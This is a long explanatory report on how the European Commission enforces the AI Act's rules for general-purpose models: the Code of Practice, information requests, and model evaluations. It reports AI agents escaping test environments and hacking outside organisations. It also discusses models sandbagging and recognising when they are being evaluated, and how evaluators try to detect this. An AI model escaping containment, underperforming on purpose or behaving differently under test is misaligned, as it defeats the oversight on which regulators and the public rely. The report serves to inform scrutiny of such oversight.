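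Regnier also warned that incident reports were "not just a tick-box" and that companies had to be precise about the measures they planned. After the RubyGems disclosure, the Commission said it was talking to OpenAI and other leading developers about planned changes to alignment and control techniques. It does not appear to have announced formal proceedings over the missing report by early December.

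OpenAI disclosed more incidents that September and introduced an internal framework for faster reporting. The company will now disclose incidents within six to twelve days, according to The Business Index's *OpenAI Gives Itself Six Days to Confess AI Safety Failures* (2026). The commitment is voluntary, and even six days is longer than the five that the Code allows for reporting a cybersecurity breach to the AI Office.

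In the wiki case, outside researchers noticed the agents' behaviour before OpenAI or the AI Office did, so faster reporting would not have solved the problem. A provider can promptly report such behaviour to the AI Office only if its own monitoring detects it.

### What the Code of Practice contains and who has signed

The Code of Practice turns the Act's broad duties into specific commitments. It has three chapters, which companies can sign separately. The first two are relevant to every provider of a general-purpose AI model, and the third only to providers of models with systemic risk.

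| Chapter | What it covers | xAI | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transparency | Documentation for the AI Office and for downstream providers | Not signed | Not signed |
| Copyright | Copyright policy, including a way for rightsholders to complain | Not signed | Not signed |
| Safety and Security | Risk assessment and mitigation, security, responsibility within the company, incident reports | Signed | Not signed |

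Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI had signed the Code by 30 July 2026, according to Soares. xAI had signed only the safety chapter, and Meta had refused to sign. There is no sign that either company had changed its position by early December.

The Act's duties still apply to both xAI and Meta. xAI must show by other adequate means that it meets its documentation and copyright duties, and Meta must do the same for every duty that applies to its models.

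The safety chapter is the most demanding. Its Commitment 8, for example, covers who inside a company is responsible for systemic risk. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) explains that a signatory must assign four responsibilities: risk oversight, risk ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. The signatory must describe this division in its safety framework, give the people concerned enough staff, money, information and computing power, and promote a healthy risk culture. The publication includes a detailed checklist for the four responsibilities because the Commission considers this part of the commitment most in need of clarification.

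### What signing changes

The Commission says in its guidelines that it will focus its enforcement on whether signatories of the Code adhere to it, and that they will benefit from "increased trust". According to Lawfare, companies that don't sign can expect more requests for information and must explain their approach in more detail. The Commission can also consider a provider's commitments under the Code when setting a fine.

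Under the Act, only providers that follow European harmonised standards get a presumption of conformity, which requires the Commission to treat them as compliant unless it can show otherwise. Signing the Code does not create this presumption, so the Commission could find that a signatory has kept its commitments and still broken the law. In practice this would be awkward, because the Commission and the AI Board have both assessed the Code as adequate for demonstrating compliance.

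Critics have reason to worry that this approach softens supervision of the companies whose models could cause the most harm. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google develop some of the world's most capable models, and the Commission has promised all three greater trust because they have signed. The Future of Life Institute argues that this makes complaints, national requests and qualified alerts more important. But most of those routes are narrow, and the AI Office can decline to act on any of them.

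Before enforcement began, researchers and civil society groups urged the Commission to use its powers "with confidence and resolve". Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, one of the organisations behind the appeal, told Soares that regulators should focus on the few providers of the most capable models and not wait for a major incident.

The Commission's case is mainly practical. A signatory has already told the AI Office how it intends to comply, in terms the office helped shape. Officials can more easily check whether a company has put somebody in charge of risk assurance than judge, with no agreed method, whether its safeguards are good enough. A non-signatory must explain its own approach from scratch, so the AI Office can reasonably ask it more questions. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, suggested to Soares that regulators could help prevent further incidents by examining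 whether companies follow their commitments under the Code, such as reassessing risks after a serious incident.

This argument is strongest if the AI Office actually checks, because a company can appoint a risk owner, complete every document and still manage its risks badly. The RubyGems case is also discouraging. OpenAI had signed the whole Code, including its deadlines for reporting incidents, but outside researchers, not OpenAI, made the incident public.

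But signing has not protected companies from formal scrutiny. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported in October that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that had hacked outside organisations. According to Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026), both companies had voluntarily given the AI Office documents, but it found these insufficient and sent formal requests. In these cases the AI Office trusted the companies enough to ask informally before using its powers.

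The promise of lighter supervision is also meant to encourage companies to sign the Code. Lawfare argues that if the AI Office visibly asks more of non-signatories, Meta will have to choose between joining and accepting heavier scrutiny. So far the difference is hard to see from outside, because the first formal requests also went to signatories.

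## Demands for documents and information

If a provider has not volunteered something to the AI Office, the Commission can demand it through a request for information under Article 91. This was the first enforcement power the Commission used after 2 August 2026.

### How a request works

Before making a request, officials may hold a structured dialogue with the provider, and the Act sets no form or length for it. Officials can learn from the dialogue which documents exist and later request them by name, and it may make a formal request unnecessary. The Commission would probably find it harder to fine a provider for a misleading remark in a dialogue than for a false answer to a formal request, because Article 101 mentions false answers in the same clause as Article 91 requests. One expert, whose views The EU AI Act Newsletter summarised before enforcement began, expected the use of structured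 dialogue to affect how seriously providers take the EU's approach.

The Commission can request the documentation that providers must already keep under Articles 53 and 55. For every model, this includes the architecture, the number of parameters, the origin of the training data, and the computing power and energy used in training. For models with systemic risk, it also includes evaluation results and a description of any adversarial testing.

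The Commission can also ask for any additional information that is "necessary for the purpose of assessing compliance". It can therefore demand material that the Act's annexes don't list, such as a timeline of a security breach or the terms on which an outside firm tested a model. The provider may have to write a new document to answer the request.

Under Article 91(4), the request must:

- state its legal basis and purpose;
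- specify the information required;
- set a deadline;
- indicate the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading information.

The article sets no minimum or maximum deadline. The Commission could allow a few days for a single document and several weeks for a long questionnaire.

The provider or its authorised representative must supply the information. If the provider is a company, the people who can legally represent it must answer on its behalf. Its lawyers may send the reply, but the company remains fully responsible for the contents. For example, if a law firm leaves a failed safety test out of a client's answer, the Commission can pursue the client.

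The Act does not define "incorrect", "incomplete" or "misleading", but the three words cover different failings. Suppose the Commission asks a provider for the results of all its tests for dangerous capabilities. An answer that reports 40 tests when the provider ran 30 is incorrect. An answer that omits the five tests the model failed is incomplete. A statement that outside testers found no serious flaws could be true and still misleading if the provider gave those testers too little access to find any.

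The scientific panel can also ask the Commission to request information that the panel needs for its own work. According to the Future of Life Institute's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*, at least one third of the members, or 20 of the 60, must authorise this. That is fewer than the 31 needed for a qualified alert, so a minority of the panel can seek information about a risk before most members are convinced. The Commission may still decline to send the request.

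### The first requests, August 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic had both told the Commission about break-ins by their AI agents before the public learned of them. At the end of July, EU officials said they would "see also if we need to follow up more formally", according to a report carried by Euronext.

The AI Office sent its first requests on Monday 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. His firm represents providers in the EU, which gives him first-hand knowledge of their dealings with the AI Office and a commercial interest in the subject. On 26 August, Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, disclosed the requests in an interview for Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. A Commission spokesman confirmed them to the press the same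 day.

Some accounts date the first requests to 1 September. TIC's en la Web's *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (2026), a Spanish blog post, explains that the Commission confirmed them at its midday press briefing that day. All three dates therefore refer to the same batch of letters, which the Commission sent on 24 August and disclosed on 26 August.

The letters had two main subjects. One was security, which the Commission raised with some developers of the most advanced models. Virkkunen told Euractiv that the Commission wanted to know how they protected their models and physical infrastructure to prevent people or an AI from stealing a model. It also asked how much access they gave outside evaluators, what they did with safety recommendations from outsiders, and how they monitored a model's use after release.

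The other subject was copyright and transparency, on which the Commission wrote to developers that had not published a summary of their training content or had not answered its informal questions about copyright. In *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026), AIAL, a research group in Ireland that reviews these summaries, reported that it had found 39 of them by 7 August and believed that providers of another 20 models had yet to publish a required one. AIAL left out older models for which enforcement starts in 2027.

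Reports conflict on which letters the figure of "more than 30" companies refers to. Euractiv wrote that the Commission had asked more than 30 companies about copyright, and it reported the security questions separately. But *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) cited a spokesman who said that more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia had received questions about safety, security and how they train their models. *EU will von OpenAI und Anthropic Klarheit über KI-Risiken* (Inside IT, 2026), a news agency report, also gives the figure as a total for both subjects.

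Mätzler's description of the letters helps reconcile these accounts. He writes that providers of models with systemic risk received "additional questions" about their duties under Article 55, which suggests a common set of questions with an extra part for the most advanced developers. The figure of more than 30 is therefore most likely the total number of recipients, not the number of advanced developers whose security the Commission was examining. Most recipients probably had to answer questions about copyright or transparency, and a smaller number, which the Commission has not published, had to answer the security questions.

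Virkkunen said the security request did not go to every provider because the Commission had already been in close dialogue with some of them for months. A provider that received no request had therefore not necessarily satisfied the AI Office. The Commission declined to name the recipients, saying that these were only requests for information, not accusations, according to TIC's en la Web. Withholding the names protects companies from suspicion before anyone has established a breach, but it also prevents customers and researchers from checking whether the AI Office wrote to the right companies.

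### What "simple request" means

Mätzler reports that the letters were titled "Simple request for information". The phrase comes from older EU laws, which give the Commission two ways to request information. In competition cases, a company doesn't have to answer a simple request, but the Commission can fine it if it answers with incorrect or misleading information. To compel an answer, the Commission adopts a formal decision, which the company can challenge in court. The Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, gives the Commission the same two options.

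Article 91 provides for only one kind of request. Its list of what a request must state closely resembles the Digital Services Act's rule for simple requests, but Article 91 has no equivalent of that Act's rule for requests by decision. The Commission can still fine a provider under Article 101 for failing to comply with an Article 91 request.

| | Competition law (Regulation 1/2003) | Digital Services Act | AI Act |
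|---|---|---|---|
| Kinds of request | Simple request or formal decision | Simple request or formal decision | One kind |
| Who may have to answer | Any company | The platform, and other businesses likely to know about a suspected breach | The provider of the model |
| Fine for failing to answer | Only after a formal decision | Only after a formal decision | Possible after any request |
| Maximum fine for a false answer | 1% of annual turnover | 1% of annual turnover | 3% of annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
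| Daily penalties for delay | Up to 5% of average daily turnover, after a formal decision | Up to 5% of average daily turnover, after a formal decision | None in Article 101 |

A provider that ignored the August letter, as it might a simple request in a competition case, would take a serious risk. Earlier in 2026, Virkkunen told a member of the European Parliament that requests for information would "become mandatory" in August, Agence Europe reported.

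The Commission seems to intend a gentler procedure than it could use under the text. Euractiv reported that if a provider leaves a request unanswered, the Commission can send a second one and then impose a fine for failure to reply. This would follow the same two steps as the older laws. A provider that had overlooked or misunderstood the first letter would have a fair chance to respond, but an uncooperative one could gain several weeks without penalty.

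The title may also affect when a provider can go to court. In competition law, companies can challenge a formal decision demanding information but not a simple request, because a simple request creates no duty to answer. A provider could argue that an Article 91 request creates such a duty whatever its title, and that it should be able to challenge the request immediately. If the courts disagreed, the provider would have to refuse to answer, wait for a fine and challenge the fine, which few companies would want to do with 3% of their turnover at risk.

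The AI Act also lets the Commission question fewer parties than the older laws do. If a model breaks into another company's computers, the Commission can compel the model's provider to explain what happened, but Article 91 does not let it demand records from the victim or answers from a cloud company that hosted the model or a firm that tested it. These companies may help voluntarily. In competition and platform cases, the Commission can also inspect a company's premises. Articles 91 to 93 contain no such power, so the AI Office depends more on written answers.

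### Follow-up questions to OpenAI and Anthropic

The Commission took a harder public tone in September, after more reports about OpenAI's agents. On 11 September, spokesperson Thomas Regnier said it was "high time" for the providers to "get their house in order", as Cornelißen reported. He also said that the AI Act was "fully enforced", although the August letters were the only formal step the Commission had announced against any provider.

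Virkkunen described the questions more fully on 9 October, in opening remarks to the scientific panel. According to Constantin, she said the first requests had gone to providers of the most advanced models around the world and covered three topics. The first was security, including whether the models ran in environments they could not break out of. Apart from the new emphasis on containment, her description matches the security questions Euractiv had reported in August. In a speech in Dublin on 14 October, she listed the topics as "security, external evaluation and monitoring how models are used".

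She named no companies in Dublin, but she had named some in an interview that Inside IT published on 12 October. She said there that the Commission had demanded information from OpenAI and Anthropic, and that several Chinese companies had also received binding requests. This is the clearest official statement that the AI Office is using Article 91 against Chinese providers, though she did not say which ones or what they had to answer.

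The Commission then asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more. According to a spokesperson quoted in a news report that Uuk summarised on 24 November, the questions concerned:

- how many incidents had happened;
- where they had affected the EU;
- how the companies had changed their risk assessment, security and safety practices in response;
- reports that new frontier models were becoming technically harder to monitor.

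The last question goes beyond the incidents. The European Commission had put the same problem on the agenda of the panel's special meeting on 9 October, along with recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build better ones. Officials may have taken the question from that discussion or already had it in mind when they called the meeting.

It is unclear how many rounds of questions the two companies received. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, cites a Bloomberg report that the Commission sent them requests in October and asked whether the breaches had hit organisations in the EU. These may be the letters described in the November report, since the questions overlap. They may also have followed a request in August, because Virkkunen's October speeches describe questions the Commission had been asking since then.

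OpenAI and Anthropic both replied. In early December, a Commission spokesperson told Bloomberg that the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the answers. The contents of the replies and the deadlines are not public. By then, no refusal by any recipient had become public, and the Commission had announced no fine for a late or false answer. Even less is publicly known about the responses to the copyright letters. The best sign of compliance would be new training summaries on companies' websites.

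### Limits on what the Commission can demand

No court appears to have ruled on a request under Article 91. The limits on such requests are likely to come from the Act and from decades of competition cases in which companies challenged similar demands by the Commission.

The information must be necessary for assessing compliance, and under Article 78 authorities may request only data that is "strictly necessary" for their work. Vague demands are therefore open to challenge. In *HeidelbergCement v Commission* (2016), the Court of Justice annulled a decision that had required a cement producer to answer a long questionnaire, because the Commission had explained its suspicions too vaguely for anyone to judge whether it needed the answers. An AI provider might find this argument harder to win, because Article 91 lets the Commission check compliance without first suspecting a breach.

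OpenAI and Anthropic could raise a more specific objection to questions about a test environment. Lawyers dispute whether the Act covers models that are still in testing, and if it doesn't, those questions may not be necessary for assessing compliance. The Commission can reasonably answer that it can't decide whether the Act applies until it knows which model was involved, where it was running and whether the company had already released it.

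A provider has little ground to refuse a request because it covers trade secrets. Article 78 instead requires the Commission to keep source code and other confidential business information secret, protect it with adequate cybersecurity, and delete it when it is no longer needed. The strongest objection is that a full answer to the August questions would describe how a company guards its model against theft, and such answers from several leading developers would together be valuable to a spy. A provider could reasonably offer to show officials its most sensitive documents on its own premises, but Article 91 doesn't entitle it to insist on this.

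Journalists and researchers can ask for the Commission's letters demanding information under the EU's law on access to documents. The Commission can refuse if releasing them would harm an investigation or a company's commercial interests, unless there is an overriding public interest in disclosure.

Legal privilege, which protects a client's communications with its lawyers, is narrower in EU competition law than American companies may expect. In *AM & S Europe v Commission* (1982), the Court of Justice protected written communications with independent lawyers qualified in a member state, if they concerned the client's rights of defence. In *Akzo Nobel v Commission* (2010), it confirmed that advice from a company's in-house lawyers has no such protection. If the courts apply the same rules to the AI Act, the Commission could demand an incident report written by a provider's legal department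 in San Francisco. It could probably also demand one written by an outside American law firm, if none of the firm's lawyers who worked on it was qualified in a member state.

A company that hands over such a report may weaken its legal position at home, because American courts usually treat voluntary disclosure to a regulator as waiving privilege against everyone else. Disclosure under compulsion may preserve the privilege. This is a practical concern for OpenAI. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) mentions a Hugging Face lawsuit among the consequences of the behaviour of OpenAI's agents. An opponent could cite the term "simple request" as evidence that the company answered by choice.

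EU law also limits the questions that the Commission can compel a company to answer. In *Orkem v Commission* (1989), the Court of Justice held that the Commission may compel a company to supply facts and existing documents, even if they help to prove an infringement, but not answers that amount to admitting the infringement, which the Commission must prove. The Court struck out questions about the purpose of the company's actions and upheld purely factual ones.

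On this reasoning, the Commission could ask OpenAI when its staff first learned that an agent had left its test environment, and could demand the logs and internal messages from that week. It could not require the company to explain why it had failed to report a serious incident "without undue delay", because any direct answer would admit the breach. Most of the questions reported in November are factual. The one about changes to safety practices is closer to asking for an admission, because a company that describes a new safeguard reveals that it previously lacked it, but what changed and when are still matters of fact.

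These protections are weaker than a suspect's right to silence in a criminal trial. They also matter less under the AI Act than in a cartel case, where companies have good reason to leave no records. Providers must write technical documentation whether or not anyone suspects them of a breach, and the Commission can obtain that documentation even if it proves one.

### Whether requests enforce anything

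Critics object that a request for information does not by itself make any model safer. In an open letter summarised by Uuk in November, three civil society groups (The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain) urged EU leaders to follow up the requests with the Act's other powers, including evaluations, fines and removal from the market. The computer scientist Stuart Russell and two members of the European Parliament joined the appeal. They also pointed out that the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves, and called on the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about computing power and test results.

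Verifying a provider's answers is the more serious problem. The AI Office can compare them with earlier documents, published material or a whistleblower's account, but it cannot tell from a written answer whether a test environment is secure. A provider can also answer accurately and completely and still reveal little, because it never ran the test that would have exposed a problem.

A request for documents or information obliges a provider to give its account in writing, and the Commission can fine it if that account is false, without having to prove that it also broke a safety rule. Requests can also expose gaps in a provider's work without technical testing, since a provider that can't produce a risk assessment has probably not done one. If the Commission later evaluates a model or orders a provider to change it, the replies will help it defend that decision in court.

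The Commission's slow follow-up is harder to defend. OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed their agents' break-ins in July, and more than four months later the Commission was still reading their answers. According to Stanciuc, Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission was preparing formal investigations into both companies and could open them that month or in January. Bloomberg's sources said the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research, despite the Act's exemption for research.

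## Testing a model: grounds, access and outside experts

A provider's written answers may not show what a model can do or how well its safeguards work, so Article 92 of the AI Act lets the AI Office test the model and lets the Commission appoint outside experts to test it. The model must also be tested before the Commission can order a provider to reduce a systemic risk.

The practical rules are in Chapter II of the European Commission's procedural regulation, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026). The Commission published a draft on 12 March 2026 and took comments until 9 April, according to the law firm CMS's *European Commission Proposes Implementing Regulation for AI Act Enforcement Proceedings* (2026). The final version entered into force on 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. This was eight days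 after the Commission gained its powers.

### When the AI Office can test a model

Article 92 of the AI Act lets the AI Office evaluate general-purpose AI models on two grounds. It can evaluate any such model to check whether the provider complies with the Act, if the information gathered under Article 91 is insufficient. It can also evaluate a model with systemic risk to investigate such risks at EU level, "in particular" after a qualified alert from the scientific panel.

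If a downstream firm complained that a model's documentation overstated its abilities, the AI Office would first have to obtain information from the provider, such as its test results. The office could then test the model if that information wasn't enough to assess the complaint. If it suspected that a model with systemic risk could help someone build a biological weapon, it could go straight to testing.

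The technology industry association CCIA Europe (2026) argued in the consultation that access to a model should always be a last resort. The Act's wording supports this in compliance cases, where a provider could object that a few more documents would have been enough. The support is weaker when the office is investigating systemic risk, because that ground doesn't depend on an earlier request for information.

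The AI Office must consult the AI Board before evaluating a model on either ground, but it doesn't need the Board's approval. Article 92 doesn't specify how the consultation should work. The Board met on 18 November and expects to meet again in early March, according to Uuk, so an evaluation planned for the winter might require a written consultation or an extra meeting.

Before the Commission requests access, the AI Office can hold a structured dialogue with the provider about its internal testing, safeguards and other measures against systemic risk. BSA, a software industry association whose members include OpenAI and Microsoft, wanted this dialogue to be compulsory (BSA, 2026). The final regulation leaves it optional, so an uncooperative provider cannot use it to delay the test.

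### From the decision to the result

The Commission requests access by adopting a decision. Like a request for information, the decision must state its legal basis, its purpose, a deadline and the possible fines. It must also give reasons and specify which technical means, tools and components the provider has to make available, and on what conditions.

The provider must then give access without undue delay and within the deadline. Before the deadline expires, it can ask for an extension, and the Commission will consider whether granting one would harm the investigation.

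AI & Partners, a business association, complained that the draft gave providers no way to contest the terms of access before complying, according to the marketing news site PPC Land (2026). The final regulation doesn't add one. However, because a request for access is a decision, a provider has a stronger case for going to court immediately than it would after a "simple request" for information. Suing would not automatically suspend the decision, so the provider would also have to persuade the court to suspend it.

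The regulation sets no minimum or maximum length for an evaluation. In *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings*, written for the Future of Life Institute, Uuk (2026) asked for evaluation periods that match the model's complexity and risk, since thorough testing takes time. The Commission can also have a provider share information in real time or close to it, for a period the Commission sets.

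The rules barely cover what happens after testing ends. The Commission does not have to send the provider a report, and if it opens a fining case, the provider gets access to the file only after receiving preliminary findings. The Commission does not have to publish the results either. Uuk asked it to publish redacted summaries, but the final regulation doesn't require them, so if a model does well, its customers may never learn that it was tested.

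### What each kind of access reveals

Article 92 mentions access through APIs or "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". An API, or application programming interface, lets a customer's software send requests to a model and receive its answers. The procedural regulation also lists internal access, model weights, hosting infrastructure and the "system state". It doesn't define these terms, but their ordinary technical meanings are fairly clear.

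**API access** lets an evaluator measure how a model behaves, for example by setting it hundreds of hacking tasks and counting how many it completes. But the responses depend on the provider's safeguards as well as the model. If the evaluator gets a refusal, it often can't tell whether the model lacks the ability, the model has learned to refuse, or a separate filter blocked the request.

**Internal access** probably covers versions and tools that the provider reserves for its staff. These might include a version from before safety training, or the full reasoning that a model writes before it answers. An evaluator can use them to compare what the model can do with what its safeguards allow.

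**Source code** covers the programs that train, run and monitor the model. An evaluator can use it to check whether a safeguard exists, when it operates, and how the provider scored its own tests. The evaluator can also find a faulty monitor that happened to work during the test. BSA argued that access to source code adds no value. This is partly right, but only for measuring a model's abilities, which depend mostly on its weights.

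**Model weights** are the model's parameters. An evaluator with access to them can retrain the model on a small set of examples to see how easily a thief could remove its safeguards, or whether it has abilities that ordinary prompts don't bring out. The evaluator can also study the model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing a text. If a provider has already published its weights, the AI Office can do much of this work without a decision.

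**Hosting infrastructure** is the hardware and software on which the model runs. Inspecting it can show who can copy the weights, whether customers use the same version the evaluator tested, and how well a test environment is sealed off. OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents got out of such environments in 2026, and querying a model through an API would reveal little about such weaknesses.

BSA pointed out that many providers rent their infrastructure from cloud companies and may have no right to let officials in. It suggested that the Commission deal with those companies directly through a separate procedure. The regulation contains no such procedure, and Article 92 obliges only the provider or its representative to give access.

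**Inspecting and changing the system state** means examining a model's internal activity as it runs and altering it. An evaluator could find the pattern of activations that appears when a model detects a test, suppress it, and see whether the model then behaves worse. Observation alone might show that the pattern and good behaviour occur together, but not that one causes the other.

BSA wanted to limit this access to inspection because it feared that the word "modify" would let officials alter a live model. The concern is reasonable for a model with millions of users. But an evaluator can experiment on a separate copy, and the Commission could require that in its decision.

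The regulation also allows access equal to "all levels of access granted to employees of the provider", and possibly more. AI & Partners correctly objected that this standard would vary from one provider to another. A company that tightly restricts its own staff might try to offer evaluators less. But the standard also makes it hard for a provider to claim that a form of access is impossible when its own researchers use it every day.

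### Speed, obstacles and logging

The Commission can set minimum requirements for performance, latency (the delay before a response) and throughput (how many requests the model can handle in a given time). These minimums matter most in tests of agents. If an evaluator sets an agent 2,000 tasks and each takes 50 requests to the model, the test needs 100,000 requests. That would take about a week at 10 requests a minute, but less than two hours at 1,000 a minute.

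Providers must also make sure that no "technical or other constraints" materially impede the evaluation. A filter that blocks questions about pathogens could be such a constraint if the evaluator is measuring how well the model can answer them. The word "other" seems broad enough to cover contract terms, such as a ban on testing for dangerous abilities.

The most disputed provision lets the Commission require a provider to disable logging that could record what the evaluators do. Uuk supported it because a provider that saw the tests could train the model to handle those particular cases without fixing the wider problem.

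CCIA Europe replied that logs are part of the cybersecurity that Article 55 requires. If someone stole an evaluator's password, the logs might be the only way for the provider to notice. BSA added that without logs a provider can't check whether officials used their access only for the stated purpose, and proposed a logging protocol agreed by both sides.

The final regulation keeps the power but allows it only "to the extent necessary" to protect the evaluation's integrity and confidentiality. Switching off every log on a system that holds a frontier model's weights would be hard to justify. As a compromise, the provider could, for instance, record who connected and when, while a third party kept the contents of the tests under seal.

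### Who carries out the tests

AI Office staff can run an evaluation themselves, or the Commission can appoint independent experts to do it. They must have relevant expertise, be independent of any provider of AI systems or models, and be able to work diligently, accurately and objectively.

The Commission normally selects experts after a public call for expressions of interest. It may use such a call to set up a standing list and later choose people from it without a new selection procedure. It can also appoint members of the scientific panel directly or hire experts through public procurement.

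CCIA Europe objected to using panel members to test models because the panel's main job is to warn the AI Office about risks. A scientist who had voted for an alert about a model might not test it with an open mind. The Commission kept the option, but it can avoid this problem by choosing members who did not vote for the alert.

To judge an expert's independence, the Commission must consider any ownership, governance, management, personnel or resources the expert shares with a provider. It must also consider the expert's past appointments as a Commission evaluator and any contracts with the provider concerned or another provider over at least the preceding 12 months. The expert must make a declaration of interests and remain independent throughout the appointment.

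A contract within those 12 months doesn't automatically exclude anyone. The European Medicines Agency has a stricter rule, which, according to Uuk, bars experts who have worked for the pharmaceutical industry in the previous three years. But an equally strict rule could leave the AI Office with few candidates, because many people who can test frontier models learned to do so at AI companies or under contract to them.

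Uuk proposed letting people move straight from industry into evaluation until 2 August 2028, with stricter rules afterwards. He also wanted to ban experts from working for a provider for 12 months after their appointment, to stop them writing favourable assessments in the hope of a job. The final regulation does not include this ban.

Experts must keep what they learn confidential, and the Commission must assess their security protocols before appointing them. Experts must also follow the Act's rules on protecting and deleting data. CCIA Europe had asked for a duty to delete data. It had also asked for a ban on one expert testing several competing providers, which the Commission did not adopt.

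A provider can send the Commission reasoned observations if it believes an expert doesn't meet the criteria. The Commission may then end the appointment, but only if the observations "manifestly and unequivocally prove" this. (The clause refers to the wrong paragraph, apparently by mistake.) The Commission may also end an appointment if new circumstances cast serious doubt on the expert's independence, or if the expert fails to protect confidential information. An objection doesn't pause the evaluation.

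### How the consultation changed the rules

The final regulation gives providers more say over who tests their models than the draft did, and it leaves the Commission's access at least as wide. This comparison relies on detailed accounts of the draft by PPC Land and in Digital Watch's *European Commission consultation closes on draft AI Act procedure rules*.

| Subject | Draft of March 2026 | Final regulation of July 2026 |
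|---|---|---|
| Kinds of access | API, internal access, source code, weights, infrastructure, system state and employee-level access | The same kinds, but access must be "appropriate to the objectives of the evaluation" |
| Quality of access | "Timely and effective" | Deadline, optional minimum speeds, and no constraints that materially impede the evaluation |
| Logging | Provider may have to "disable and remove" it | Provider may have to "disable" it |
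| Checks on experts' independence | Contracts over the previous 12 months, and shared ownership, management or resources | Contracts over at least 12 months, previous appointments by the Commission, and a declaration of interests |
| Provider's objections to an expert | No formal right | Reasoned observations, which can lead to the end of the appointment |
| Real-time information | Commission defines the method | Commission may first invite the provider to suggest another method |

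Industry groups failed to get weights, source code, employee-level access or the logging power removed from the text. BSA argued that the Commission had gone beyond Article 92, and this could be argued in court, because an implementing regulation cannot create powers that the Act doesn't contain. The argument looks weak for weights, which fit easily within "further appropriate technical means", but stronger for logging, which isn't mentioned in Article 92. The Commission would probably answer that the Act requires it to set detailed conditions for evaluations, and that a test may not be fair if the provider can watch it.

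Uuk also wanted the regulation to say expressly that evaluators can test a model with and without its safeguards. It doesn't, but providers must give access to every element of the model the evaluation needs, which should be enough in most cases. Whether the Commission can demand access to a model the provider has never released is a separate dispute.

### What tests can miss

Research from 2025 and 2026 supports the Commission's decision not to rely on APIs alone. Uuk cites a preliminary evaluation of OpenAI's o3 model in April 2025 by METR, an American nonprofit that tests advanced models. METR warned that its methods were "not robust to sandbagging by the model". Sandbagging means deliberately underperforming, so a low score might have understated the model's ability. METR also said it lacked information important for interpreting the results.

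Charnock and colleagues found in a January 2026 study that outside evaluators typically get only API-level access and cannot examine a model's activations or weights.

Testing is even harder when models can recognise tests. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham and colleagues gave models 1,000 prompts and transcripts, some from tests and some from real use, and asked which were which. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83, compared with 0.92 for a human baseline. The study measured whether models could recognise a test when asked, not whether they behaved differently as a result.

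Anthropic's 2025 system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 describes an experiment that came closer to testing that. Researchers suppressed activation patterns linked to recognising artificial situations, and in some tests the model then misbehaved more often. This kind of experiment requires modifying a model's internal state, which an ordinary API doesn't allow.

But deeper access does not guarantee a clear answer. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), by Taylor and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, describes a contest between two teams. One trained five models, some of which deliberately underperformed in certain conditions, and the other tried to identify the underperforming ones. Tests of the models' outputs failed when a model convincingly imitated a weaker one. Methods that examined the models' internals seemed promising but were prone to false alarms.

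Retraining was better at revealing what the models could do. A single correct demonstration brought out the full performance of the underperforming models, but it sometimes improved the others too, so a higher score did not prove that a model had been deliberately underperforming. This is a smaller problem for a regulator than it was for the contestants, because the AI Office mainly needs to know how dangerous a model could be, and it can learn that without proving that any underperformance was deliberate.

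### The security risk of wide access

The best argument against giving evaluators a model's weights is that somebody could steal them, since every additional copy or user account gives an attacker another target. A thief could run the model without the provider's filters and retrain it for any purpose. BSA cites a 2024 report by the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, that identified 38 ways to attack a company's weights.

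BSA also warned that governments with weaker security or hostile aims could demand the same access once the EU had set the precedent. It noted that the Code of Practice doesn't require signatories to give outside evaluators model weights, and allows testing through an API, on the provider's premises or in secure hardware.

But the alternatives BSA proposes narrow the disagreement. It would accept "secure execution environments that preserve developer custody", in which evaluators work with a model on protected machines and the provider keeps control of the weights. The procedural regulation allows this, because evaluators can have access to the weights without being given a copy. An evaluator could retrain a test copy on the provider's own hardware, read its activations and delete it afterwards.

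Testing a model on the provider's own machines would provide most of the benefits of deep access with much less risk of the weights being stolen. But evaluators would then depend on the company they are investigating, so they would need a way to confirm that they had received the right model and some protection against being watched. The Commission has little reason to keep a frontier model's weights on its own computers unless a provider gives it grounds to distrust tests run anywhere else.

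### The AI Office's testing capacity

As of early December 2026, the Commission does not appear to have opened a formal evaluation of any model. If OpenAI's and Anthropic's replies to its requests for information are insufficient, the AI Office will have grounds to evaluate their models for compliance.

The AI Office can still learn something about a released model without using Article 92, by testing it as an ordinary customer would. It has also paid for outside help. The Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #77* reported on a €9.08 million tender in six lots, or about €1.5 million each on average. Five of them cover particular risks:

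- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and accidents;
- cyber offence;
- loss of control;
- harmful manipulation;
- sociotechnical risks, which arise from the way people and institutions use AI.

For each risk, contractors hold workshops with the AI Office to describe how harm could occur and to set thresholds for concern. They also build evaluation tools that are "private to the Commission", according to the Commission's tender notice. Keeping the tools private makes it harder for providers to train their models to pass the evaluations.

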